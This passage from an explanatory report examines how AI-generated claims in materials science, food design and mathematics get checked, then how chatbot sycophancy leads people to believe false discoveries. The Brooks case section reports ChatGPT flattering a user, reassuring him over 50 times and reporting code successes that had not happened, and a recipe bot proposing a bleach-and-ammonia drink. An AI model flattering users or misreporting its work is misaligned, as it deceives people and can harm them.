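Chemists also measure which elements the sample contains, but most methods give an average over the whole sample. A mixture of equal amounts of AB and AC has the same overall composition as the single compound A₂BC, so chemists cannot tell from the average which one they have made. A pure sample avoids this problem, but solid products are often hard to separate.

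Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the sample is impure. In 2023 a South Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, partly because its resistance dropped sharply at about 104 °C. Within weeks, other laboratories made their own samples and traced the drop to a copper sulfide impurity. Replication worked quickly because the recipe was simple, but it would not have helped if every laboratory had misidentified the impurity in the same way.

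### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, combined several of these steps. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software chose the recipes and analysed the X-ray patterns. In November 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Materials proposed in a model's dialogue would need the same checks, although A-Lab's targets did not come from a dialogue.

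According to Chemistry World, Robert Palgrave of University College London soon raised serious concerns on the social network X, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. In a 2024 paper, they and their colleagues, including Leeman and Liu, reported problems with 35 of the 36 syntheses that A-Lab had classed as full successes, some of which had more than one problem. In 24 cases, the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and the data did not show any ordering. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly. In eight, the analysis had used a different structure from the predicted one, and in three the compound was already in the database. The group concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

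One of the 24 was Mg₃NiO₄. If the magnesium and nickel atoms were in the predicted order, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees, but that peak was missing. The spacing of the atoms suggested a random mixture instead. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture its width changes roughly in proportion to the composition. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, close to the 25% expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years as catalysts.

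Heat helps explain why disorder is so common. The stable form of a material at a given temperature is the one with the lowest free energy. At 1,000 °C, random mixing in this ratio lowers the free energy by about 0.03 electronvolts per atom, which can outweigh a small computed advantage for the ordered version. Five of the other disputed compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

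Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab group, replied that its aim was to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also conceded that a human could do a better refinement.

*Author Correction*, published by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues about two years after the original article, addressed the concerns about both structures and novelty. According to Briefly's *Author correction*, a manual re-analysis supported the system's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. "New" now meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The group counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so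 the robots could succeed by making a compound that chemists had known since the 1980s. The critics were right about discovery, but the re-analysis supports a more limited claim about automated synthesis.

The same problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures by gradually removing noise from random ones. In January 2025 its developers reported that it had predicted the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and that they had made a disordered version of it. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) found that the structure matched one that chemists first reported in 1971. The older compound was in MatterGen's reference data, but the two descriptions looked different because one was rotated by 90 degrees.

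Juelsholt also re-analysed the X-ray data. The original refinement had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. His analysis gave 43% tantalum and 57% chromium among the metal atoms, closer to the old compound's 50–50 split than to the predicted one-third tantalum. He also found 10% chromium oxide as an impurity, compared with 2% in the original analysis. He cautions that his composition could be wrong too, because the developers had not described their X-ray instrument.

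MatterGen's developers could argue that the compound is new because nobody had reported its exact one-to-two ratio before. Chemists disagree about whether a new ratio in a known series counts as a new material. It could still be valuable if it had better properties, but this one apparently did not. Its bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the old compound. One example can't show how often MatterGen repeats its training data, but it shows that an automated novelty check can miss a match in its own database.

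### Whether a new food is safe and edible

A food has to pass several kinds of test, and passing one is little evidence that it will pass the others. The easiest test is to check what each ingredient is and whether people can eat it. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a recipe bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A user entered water, bleach and ammonia as the available ingredients, and the bot generated a recipe for an "aromatic water mix", presented as a refreshing drink. Mixing bleach with ammonia releases toxic chloramine gas. The user was testing the bot, and Pak'nSave warned in its terms that nobody reviewed the recipes. Checking the ingredients against a list of permitted ones would have ruled out this recipe before any taste test.

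Permitted ingredients can still be dangerous. Raw kidney beans contain a protein that causes vomiting unless thorough boiling destroys it, so checking the ingredients of a bean dish isn't enough to show that it is safe. For a new additive, toxicologists commonly find the highest daily dose that does no observable harm to animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. If that dose is 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for a 70-kilogram adult is 350 milligrams a day. Animal studies can miss rare reactions and some effects of long-term consumption in people.

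Allergens need to be handled separately, because an amount that is harmless to most people can kill someone with an allergy. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (Datta, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) recommends building allergen control into models as a hard constraint. Otherwise, a system that gives each recipe one overall score could rate a recipe containing undeclared peanut highly because its flavour is better. Scientists compare an unfamiliar protein's sequence with those of known allergens, but this can miss an allergen unlike any in the database.

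A food's microbial safety depends partly on its acidity and water activity. Water activity is the vapour pressure of the water in a food divided by that of pure water at the same temperature, so pure water has a value of 1. It measures how much of the water microbes can use. Even a moist food can have a low water activity if its water contains a lot of salt or sugar. The bacterium that causes botulism does not grow below a pH of about 4.6, and most harmful bacteria cannot grow below a water activity of about 0.85. Bacteria can survive conditions in which they cannot grow, so food scientists may also add microbes to a sample and count them during storage.

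Shelf life takes longer to measure. Manufacturers can speed up the test by storing food at a higher temperature. If a spoilage reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C, three months at 40 °C are equivalent to a year at 20 °C. This method fails if the heat causes a different change, such as melting a fat that would have stayed solid. Datta and colleagues say that models still cannot fully predict how ingredients behave in storage, and that predicting how people will perceive a food remains an open problem.

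Blind tasting measures how a food tastes to people. The tasters do not know which product they are eating, and each gets the samples in a random order so that no product benefits from always coming first. Their preferences do not show that a food is safe, because tasters cannot detect a slow-acting toxin.

Some foods also need a regulator's approval. In the European Union, a food that people there did not eat to a significant degree before May 1997 generally needs authorisation as a novel food. The European Food Safety Authority has nine months to give its opinion, but this period pauses when it asks for more data. A new recipe made from familiar ingredients usually needs no authorisation, so an AI system could get one into a restaurant much more easily.

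### What the burger tasters found

Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), a Stanford group, took this easier route in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*. They trained a diffusion model, not a language model in dialogue, on 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com. It learned to turn random noise into a list of ingredients, then into quantities. It could choose only from the 146 ingredients in its data, which excluded non-foods such as bleach.

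*Generative AI for material design* (Tac and Kuhl, 2026) calculates that 146 ingredients allow 8.9 × 10⁴³ combinations, far too many to cook. The researchers generated a million recipes and assumed that those the model produced most often would taste best. To find something new, they first removed recipes too similar to any in the training data. They counted an ingredient as different if only one of the two recipes contained it or if the amounts differed by at least a factor of two. One of their two "delicious" burgers differed from every training recipe in at least three ingredients, and the other in at least six.

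The model also generated an approximate Big Mac recipe that was not in its training data. This took an average of 7.3 million samples, which is remarkably few given the number of possible combinations. But the researchers could recognise the recipe only because they already had it, so the result doesn't show that the model could have identified it as good.

The recipes specified only ingredients and amounts, so an executive chef worked out how to cook them. Other chefs prepared five burgers, and 101 people in a San Francisco restaurant tasted all five and a Big Mac blind. In a follow-up, *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) added 469 plant-based recipes to the training data and tested six more burgers with 101 tasters. The table gives some of the average scores out of seven.

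| Burger | Survey | Overall | Flavour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Mac | First | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| More novel "delicious" burger | First | 5.7 | 5.8 | No significant difference from Big Mac |
| Mushroom | First | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Bean, chosen for nutrition | First | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Mushroom | Second | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Sweet oat | Second | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Savoury oat | Second | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

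The evidence that the delicious burger beat the Big Mac is weak. Based on the published averages and spreads, a gap in overall liking as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The group made 15 such comparisons without correcting for their number. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant more than half the time. The data better support the claim that the delicious burger was not much worse than a Big Mac. The bean burger's deficit of 1.5 points is far too large to be due to chance.

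The comparison also didn't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the cooking, since chefs made the generated burgers and the Big Macs came from a fast-food chain. A fairer test of the model would have the same chefs cook popular human recipes from the training data. In the second survey, the chef also adjusted the quantities, and the Big Mac scores came from the earlier tasters. Tac and Kuhl acknowledge that they tested people and AI working together, and that a direct comparison with the same tasters would be stronger.

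The first mushroom burger had about 6% of the Big Mac's estimated environmental impact, but people liked it less. The second matched the Big Mac on overall liking and had just under a third of its impact. Neither survey tested shelf life, and the second excluded people with allergies to dairy, wheat, soy, eggs, corn or the onion family. The results therefore support a claim about what burger eaters enjoyed in one restaurant, which may be most of what a restaurant wants to know about a recipe made from ordinary ingredients.

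### What a proof assistant checks

Checking a mathematical claim requires no lab work or taste tests. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final check. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many bad ideas came before it, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the check again. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*, AI systems have formally verified two proofs that had won their authors the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

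Lean checks the proof of the formal statement it receives, but a person must still check that the statement means what they intended. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and division by zero as 0, so a statement that looks right in ordinary notation may mean something else in Lean. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because no such primes exist.

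A reader should also look at the list of axioms the proof uses, which Lean can print, in case someone has added one that assumes the conclusion. These checks take some expertise, but they are much less work than following the proof, because the reader needs to understand the statement and its definitions, which might fill a page, while the kernel checks the argument, which can run to thousands of lines.

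### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI proved a result that fits the official wording of a famous problem but may not answer the question most mathematicians had in mind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, ν its viscosity, p the pressure divided by the density, and f any external force per unit of mass, such as gravity. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution.

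The official statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows four answers. Answer A is that every smooth flow in unlimited space stays smooth when there is no external force. Answer C is that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. B and D are the corresponding answers for flows that repeat in space. A and C could both be true, because flows might break down only when a force makes them do so.

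OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents proved statements C and D of the problem. The company gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, and the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens. The agents could run code and consult a stored copy of the internet, and staff passed useful ideas between groups. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

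Copies of a model produced the proof in an enormous conversation, but nobody has to read that conversation to believe the result. On the day of the announcement, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the Lean certification all but guaranteed the proof's correctness.

Less than two weeks later, the argument was about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists want to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that OpenAI settled the Clay problem as written, but said, "The most important problem is unsolved." OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so without the force it would never move. On 18 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that the method cannot extend to the unforced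 case, even for a fluid that is already moving.

Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends including a force because every known fluid is subject to one. The objection is that this force is extremely contrived. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) complicates that objection by showing that, under some measures of the size of a change, an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can make the flow break down. This is not true under other measures, and it does not mean that a typical force causes a breakdown. Similarly, there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number, but a number picked at random from a continuous range is almost certain not to be a fraction.

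Any error here was outside the Lean file. The formal statement can match answer C exactly without answer C being what specialists wanted to know. OpenAI disclosed which answers it had proved, and Fefferman's wording had allowed them for 26 years. Systems that try every permitted version of a question will tend to solve the easiest one first, so people who set problems for them need to consider whether a solution to each version would satisfy them.

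Lean also does not make a proof easy to understand. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians were not learning much from the AI-generated proof. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, have since completed a more readable account and claim no original mathematical contribution. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used a model to write a proof of a related result on fluids without viscosity, which OpenAI acknowledges they proved first. Lean verified their proof within a week, but more than two weeks later they were still struggling to make it readable. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, writes that practical uses in engineering may be years away, if they ever arrive.

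### Why proofs have been accepted fastest

The three fields differ in how quickly and cheaply someone can get a decisive answer.

| Claim | Main costs of checking | Speed | What can stay unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Computing and a careful reading of the formal statement | 17 hours for OpenAI's translation and check | Whether it answers the intended question, and whether it is new or important |
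| A new material | Synthesis, instruments and specialists | Days for a simple robotic synthesis, sometimes years by hand | Disorder, impurities, long-term behaviour and the cost of production |
| A new food | Safety tests, storage trials and tasting panels | Hours for a tasting, but months or years for shelf life and approval | Rare reactions, long-term health effects and whether people keep buying it |

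A low false-positive rate matters as much as speed. Suppose a false theorem, correctly stated in Lean, has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Even if only ten of a million suggested theorems were true, and Lean received valid proofs of eight, about 89% of the theorems that passed would be true. With the laboratory test from the earlier example, less than 0.02% would be. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof that passes Lean even if nearly all the system's other suggestions are wrong, but a materials chemist still needs to know a good deal about where a suggestion came from.

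OpenAI's proof was accepted within days, whereas the A-Lab correction took about two years and Juelsholt's paper on MatterGen appeared 15 months after the original claim. The two materials claims were disputed, so they exaggerate the usual delay in materials science, but the reason for the delay is common. The A-Lab critics had to rebuild data from graphs and argue about which structure explained the data better, and another expert could reasonably ask for a new sample. Checking whether one line of Lean follows from the one before doesn't require that sort of judgement.

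Fast checks also improve the search itself. Agents can submit a proof step to Lean, see that it fails and try another, thousands of times a day. Materials researchers can similarly screen candidates by computed stability, but those that pass must still wait to be synthesised, which helps to explain the backlog of untested hypotheses. Food developers have no equivalent program for flavour, so they still need people to taste the food.

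Claims within one field can differ just as much in how they can be checked. A restaurant can learn in an evening whether people like a burger, but not whether eating it for ten years is good for them. In mathematics, there is no formal check for a model's claim that a conjecture is interesting, even if Lean can settle whether the conjecture is true.

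## How unchecked suggestions come to be taken as discoveries

Most of a chatbot's suggestions are never tested in a laboratory or checked with a proof assistant, but some people come to believe them anyway. This can happen without anyone lying, because a long conversation can feel like a series of tests that an idea has passed, even if it included no tests.

### From a passing thought to an apparent result

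The process often begins when a person mentions a half-formed idea. The model praises it and adds detail, such as a name, an equation or a list of uses. All of this becomes input for the next reply, in the same form as anything the person knows to be true. After a few more turns there may be a named theory with several equations and a computer program, and the person may take the amount of technical detail as confirmation. But the model produced that detail by continuing the text, so it is no better evidence than the figures in the silk proposal.

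The praise is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. One cause is training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites several measurements of how common it is. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found it in 58% of cases across medical and mathematical questions, and in 15% of cases the model changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when users simply stated a wrong belief, models from seven families agreed 64% of the time on average. Even if those models had agreed with every correct belief, they would have been only about 1.6 times as likely to agree with a correct belief as with a wrong one.

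Users are unlikely to correct the problem by choosing blunter chatbots. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the system again.

### Why a rational person is misled

A chatbot can choose accurate examples because they fit a person's guess. This problem is subtler than flattery, which is easy to discount once the person notices it.

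Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". Suppose also that a tenth of the examples that fit the broader rule go up by two. If a friend picks an example at random from those that fit the true rule and gets 8, 10, 12, that result is ten times as likely under the narrower rule as under the broader one. The probability of the narrower rule should then rise from 50% to 91%.

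Now suppose the person guesses the narrower rule and a chatbot picks an example to match. The chatbot would produce something like 8, 10, 12 whichever rule was true, so the likelihood ratio is one and the probability should stay at 50%. A person who doesn't know how the chatbot chose the example will still raise the probability to 91%, and to 99% after a second example. They are applying Bayes' rule correctly, but with a false assumption about where the examples came from.

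Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Imagine many people who each adopt a guess with a probability equal to their belief in it, and a chatbot that generates an example from each person's guess. Averaged over the people and the examples,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where h is any possible rule, d₀ is the first example and d₁ is the chatbot's. In the case above, half the people guess the narrower rule and become 91% sure of it. Of the other half, a tenth see an example that goes up by two and also move to 91% for the narrower rule, while the rest rule it out. The average belief in the narrower rule is still 50%. The group has made no progress, although everyone in it is now more certain. This is the martingale property again, which also appeared in the mathematical model of debate. With examples drawn from the true rule, by contrast, people's beliefs would move towards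 that rule over time.

### The 2-4-6 task with people

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of the number game described earlier, in which models seldom looked for evidence against their own guesses. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers, guessed the rule and rated their guess from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). Everyone saw 2, 4, 6 first, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the other two sets. The table shows the results for four of the five conditions.

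| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess while obeying the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess while obeying the rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth condition, the chatbot had instructions to validate the person's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% found the rule.

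People who used the default chatbot ended slightly more confident than they began, though about 94% of them were wrong. Those who saw random numbers lost most of their confidence. That was usually the right response, since seven in ten of them had still not found the rule.

Random numbers worked better than numbers chosen to contradict the guess, likely because the chosen numbers can rule out that guess but leave similar ones open. For example, the set 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps". A random set such as 44, 6, 18 rules out both.

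The difference between random numbers and the default chatbot is far too large to be chance, but the difference between numbers that fit the guess (8.4%) and numbers that contradicted it (14.1%) could be chance. More people dropped out of the random condition than any other, and about 16% of people in it gave no final rating. Even if a sixth of that group had dropped out and would all have failed, its success rate would still have been about 25%.

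The experiment has no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show that the default chatbot was worse than thinking alone. People in Wason's original study mostly chose confirming examples on their own. The task was also a five-minute game that paid $1.10, and people may be warier, or more attached to their guesses, when they care about the answer.

OpenAI had worked to make its models less sycophantic before it released GPT-5.1. Evidently, a chatbot can become less effusive and still show people mainly what fits their guesses.

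### Three weeks with a new kind of mathematics

Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, came to believe in May 2025 that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, draws on his whole ChatGPT history. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The model therefore wrote over nine-tenths of the conversation, though the dialogue was not strictly self-generated.

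Brooks watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When he remarked that mathematics seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), within 36 messages of his first question ChatGPT was telling him that he had "pierced the veil". The conversation led to "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time.

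Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the theory was real. Each time, it reassured him. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack encryption, but they made little headway, and it then reported successes that had not happened. Brooks, who had not finished high school, could not tell the real results from the false ones. The mathematician Terence Tao, who assessed the ideas for the reporters, said that they mixed the precise meanings of terms with looser ones. He also said that models often cheat when a user asks for code to verify something, and that their long, numbered replies look rigorous.

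Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later applied the company's safety tools to one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages, and in 91% it flattered him as unique.

Nine days after the question about pi, Brooks began warning security agencies in Canada and the United States that he could break standard encryption. Almost nobody replied. The silence was some evidence against his theory, but ChatGPT attributed it to the seriousness of his findings. If both a reply and silence were taken as support, neither could count against the theory.

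Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped end the episode. When Brooks first took the theory to it, he asked leading questions, and it replied that the theory, if it worked, would be the product of an almost unprecedented mind. On 24 May he started again and described the claim neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. For half an hour Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until he was convinced that the theory was false and ChatGPT's replies agreed.

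The reporters then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 short excerpts from the original conversation to continue. Wherever in the conversation they started, both responded much as ChatGPT had, affirming the claimed breakthroughs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who would spoil the scene by stopping the story. The text the models received seems to have mattered more here than the choice of model.

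Brooks told Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that the experience was the most traumatic of his life. He has sued OpenAI, which called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, but his therapist did not think he was psychotic. One case can't show how often this happens or how much it depends on the person's state of mind.

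Milton describes another man in the same support group who spent five months and more than $25,000 on a project that his chatbot told him was leading to a unified theory of physics. The project ended after he hired programmers. Unlike the chatbot, they had his files to check, and they found meaningless fragments of code.

### Starting again with a fresh model

Some online advice for people in this position turns Brooks's second attempt with Gemini into a procedure. The person opens a new conversation with a different model, switches off its memory of past chats, and describes the work without claiming it as their own. They decide how much weight to give the verdict before reading it. If the verdict is critical, they don't take it back to the first chatbot, because it will probably produce a persuasive rebuttal.

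If the idea survives, the person should turn it into a specific prediction that existing theories do not make, publicly record the planned test and analysis, and then run the test. They should write to experts only after that, with a short summary and the raw data.

Asking a model to assess an idea is a quick first step, but the results vary. In one informal trial in 2025, a user gave three models an essay arguing that ageing is largely a side effect of the body's defences against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly. GPT-5 rated its novelty as moderate, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated it 2 out of 10 because biologists had studied the idea for decades. Someone hoping for good news could have stopped after Gemini's reply.

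The second step, demanding a definite prediction, would exclude some real science. Darwin's theory gained much of its early support by explaining facts that naturalists already knew, and mathematicians need proofs instead of experiments. An idea can also pass this step without being worth pursuing. A theory that there are 20 people in a certain room is new and testable, but useless. Still, the demand would have exposed chronoarithmics early, because someone could easily have tested its claim to break encryption by giving Brooks a coded message to read.

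A more troubling objection is that such warnings discourage people with sound ideas. Models have contributed to real results, including the pollen adhesive and the solution to Erdős problem 728, so a chatbot's help is no reason to reject a claim. Chatbots may encourage amateurs, and experts may ignore them, whether their ideas are good or bad.

### Invented references in the scientific record

Professional scientists also pass on text they have not checked. References are a convenient way to measure this because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers shared before peer review), and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

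Zhao and colleagues used software to search for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were web pages or titles that the software had misread, so the group cleaned the list and searched again, finally using Google Scholar. Because some references had gone unmatched at a steady rate before chatbots became common, the group counted only the rise above that rate as invented.

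| Collection | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of 2025, the year's total would be 146,932. Almost two-thirds of the August figure came from journal articles, which have far more references in total.

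The method attributes the whole rise to models, although it can't identify which references a model invented. In support of that attribution, invented references were more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in individual papers that showed more of those signs. The total could also be too low, because the group accepted a title if several papers cited it, so an invented title that enough authors had copied would have counted as real. Such titles already appear in Google Scholar, where an author who looks one up may take the entry as proof that the work exists.

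Most of the affected papers cited mainly real work. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Typically, the author seems to have accepted a list of mostly real suggestions without looking up each one.

An invented reference shows that nobody checked that line of the paper, which is a reason to wonder whether anyone checked the rest, though it does not make the main claim false. Zhao and colleagues think papers more often cite a real source that does not support their claim, and that this is harder to detect. Their audit did not count these errors.

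### What preprint servers and journals have done

Existing checks miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators, whose role did not include auditing bibliographies, miss 78.8% of those in submissions. The group also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The highest-impact journals had lower rates and the lowest-impact journals had higher ones, with no clear trend in between.

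Since then arXiv has tightened its rules several times. It stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because, it said, models had written many of them. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning with two detection methods. Model-written text was more common among reviews, but reviews are a small part of the total, so there were almost six times as many model-written papers of other kinds as model-written reviews. The policy also affects some fields much more than others, and could remove half the papers on computers and society.

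In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. After the ban, an author's papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. According to 404 Media, sufficient evidence includes invented references or a leftover note to replace illustrative figures with real ones. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence". This threshold protects honest authors with untidy bibliographies, but fabrications without obvious traces will not meet it. Research-integrity specialists quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

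The number of papers is a problem in itself. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. A rejected paper counts towards the limit, according to 闻乐 (2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the author who submits the paper, so members of large groups can take turns.

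Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again, to 42,000, in the first month under the limit. They might have risen further without it, so one month of data is weak evidence of its effect. A limit on quantity gives moderators more time per paper, but it doesn't separate sound claims from unsound ones.

Journals have mostly responded to AI-assisted writing with policies on disclosure and acceptable use. He and Bu (2026), cited by Zhao and colleagues, concluded that these policies had failed to curb the surge in such writing.

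### Cranks and false discoveries are much older

People were announcing false discoveries long before chatbots. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual-motion machines and for squaring the circle, because it had received so many worthless ones. Trained scientists have made similar mistakes. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot reported a new form of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of others said they had seen it too. The following year the physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers still reported the same results. The false claim about LK-99 also arose without a chatbot.

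The wish to have discovered something and the habit of looking for agreement are older than language models. But models have made it much easier to produce work that looks professional, and a professional look used to be a useful sign that the author knew the subject. Suppose a physicist receives 1,000 unsolicited theories, 10 of them sound, and a professional look once sorted them as well as the laboratory test sorted the 1,000 suggestions in the previous section. Then 58 theories would have looked professional, and 8 of those (14%) would have been sound. If models make 800 of the 990 unsound theories look professional, the physicist has 808 plausible documents to read, and only 1% of them are sound, the same share as among all 1,000 theories.

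This harms people with good ideas as well as readers, because a clear, well-organised letter from an unknown author now gets less attention than it once did. A language model can also offer encouragement at any hour, whereas a friend would have tired of chronoarithmics long before the 300 hours that Brooks spent on it.

No one knows how many more people now believe in false discoveries. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, but that figure covers all causes and doesn't measure how many of those users have a theory. Submission counts aren't a better measure, because some of the extra papers report good research that AI helped people finish sooner. Chatbots can also correct mistakes, as Gemini did when Brooks finally asked it a neutral question.

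### Safeguards with evidence and without

The best-tested safeguard is to get examples from a source that does not know the person's guess. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, this raised the discovery rate about fivefold over the default chatbot, although someone had to know the rule to make the list of examples. In research, measurements can supply such examples. Asking for examples that contradict the guess also produced a higher discovery rate than the default (14.1% against 5.9%), but the evidence for that difference is weaker. Models solving similar puzzles themselves have also done better when instructed to look for opposites.

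Companies have changed their chatbots too. Milton reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on GPT-5 and says this cut improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80%. A calm person with a false theory might never trigger the responses meant for users in distress. OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and the psychiatrist who read Brooks's transcript wants chatbots to interrupt very long conversations. Both ideas are sensible, but there is no published evidence that either prevents false discoveries.

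Checking an idea in a fresh conversation is still mostly untested advice, supported by Brooks's experience and a few informal trials. A proper test would not be hard. Researchers could collect several hundred ideas that specialists had already checked, have a fresh model judge each one from a neutral description, and count its mistakes. They could then repeat the test with leading descriptions to see how much the wording matters. If the model passed 80% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of eight. An idea's chance of being sound would then rise from, say, 1% to about 7.5%, which is enough to justify asking an expert but not announcing a discovery.
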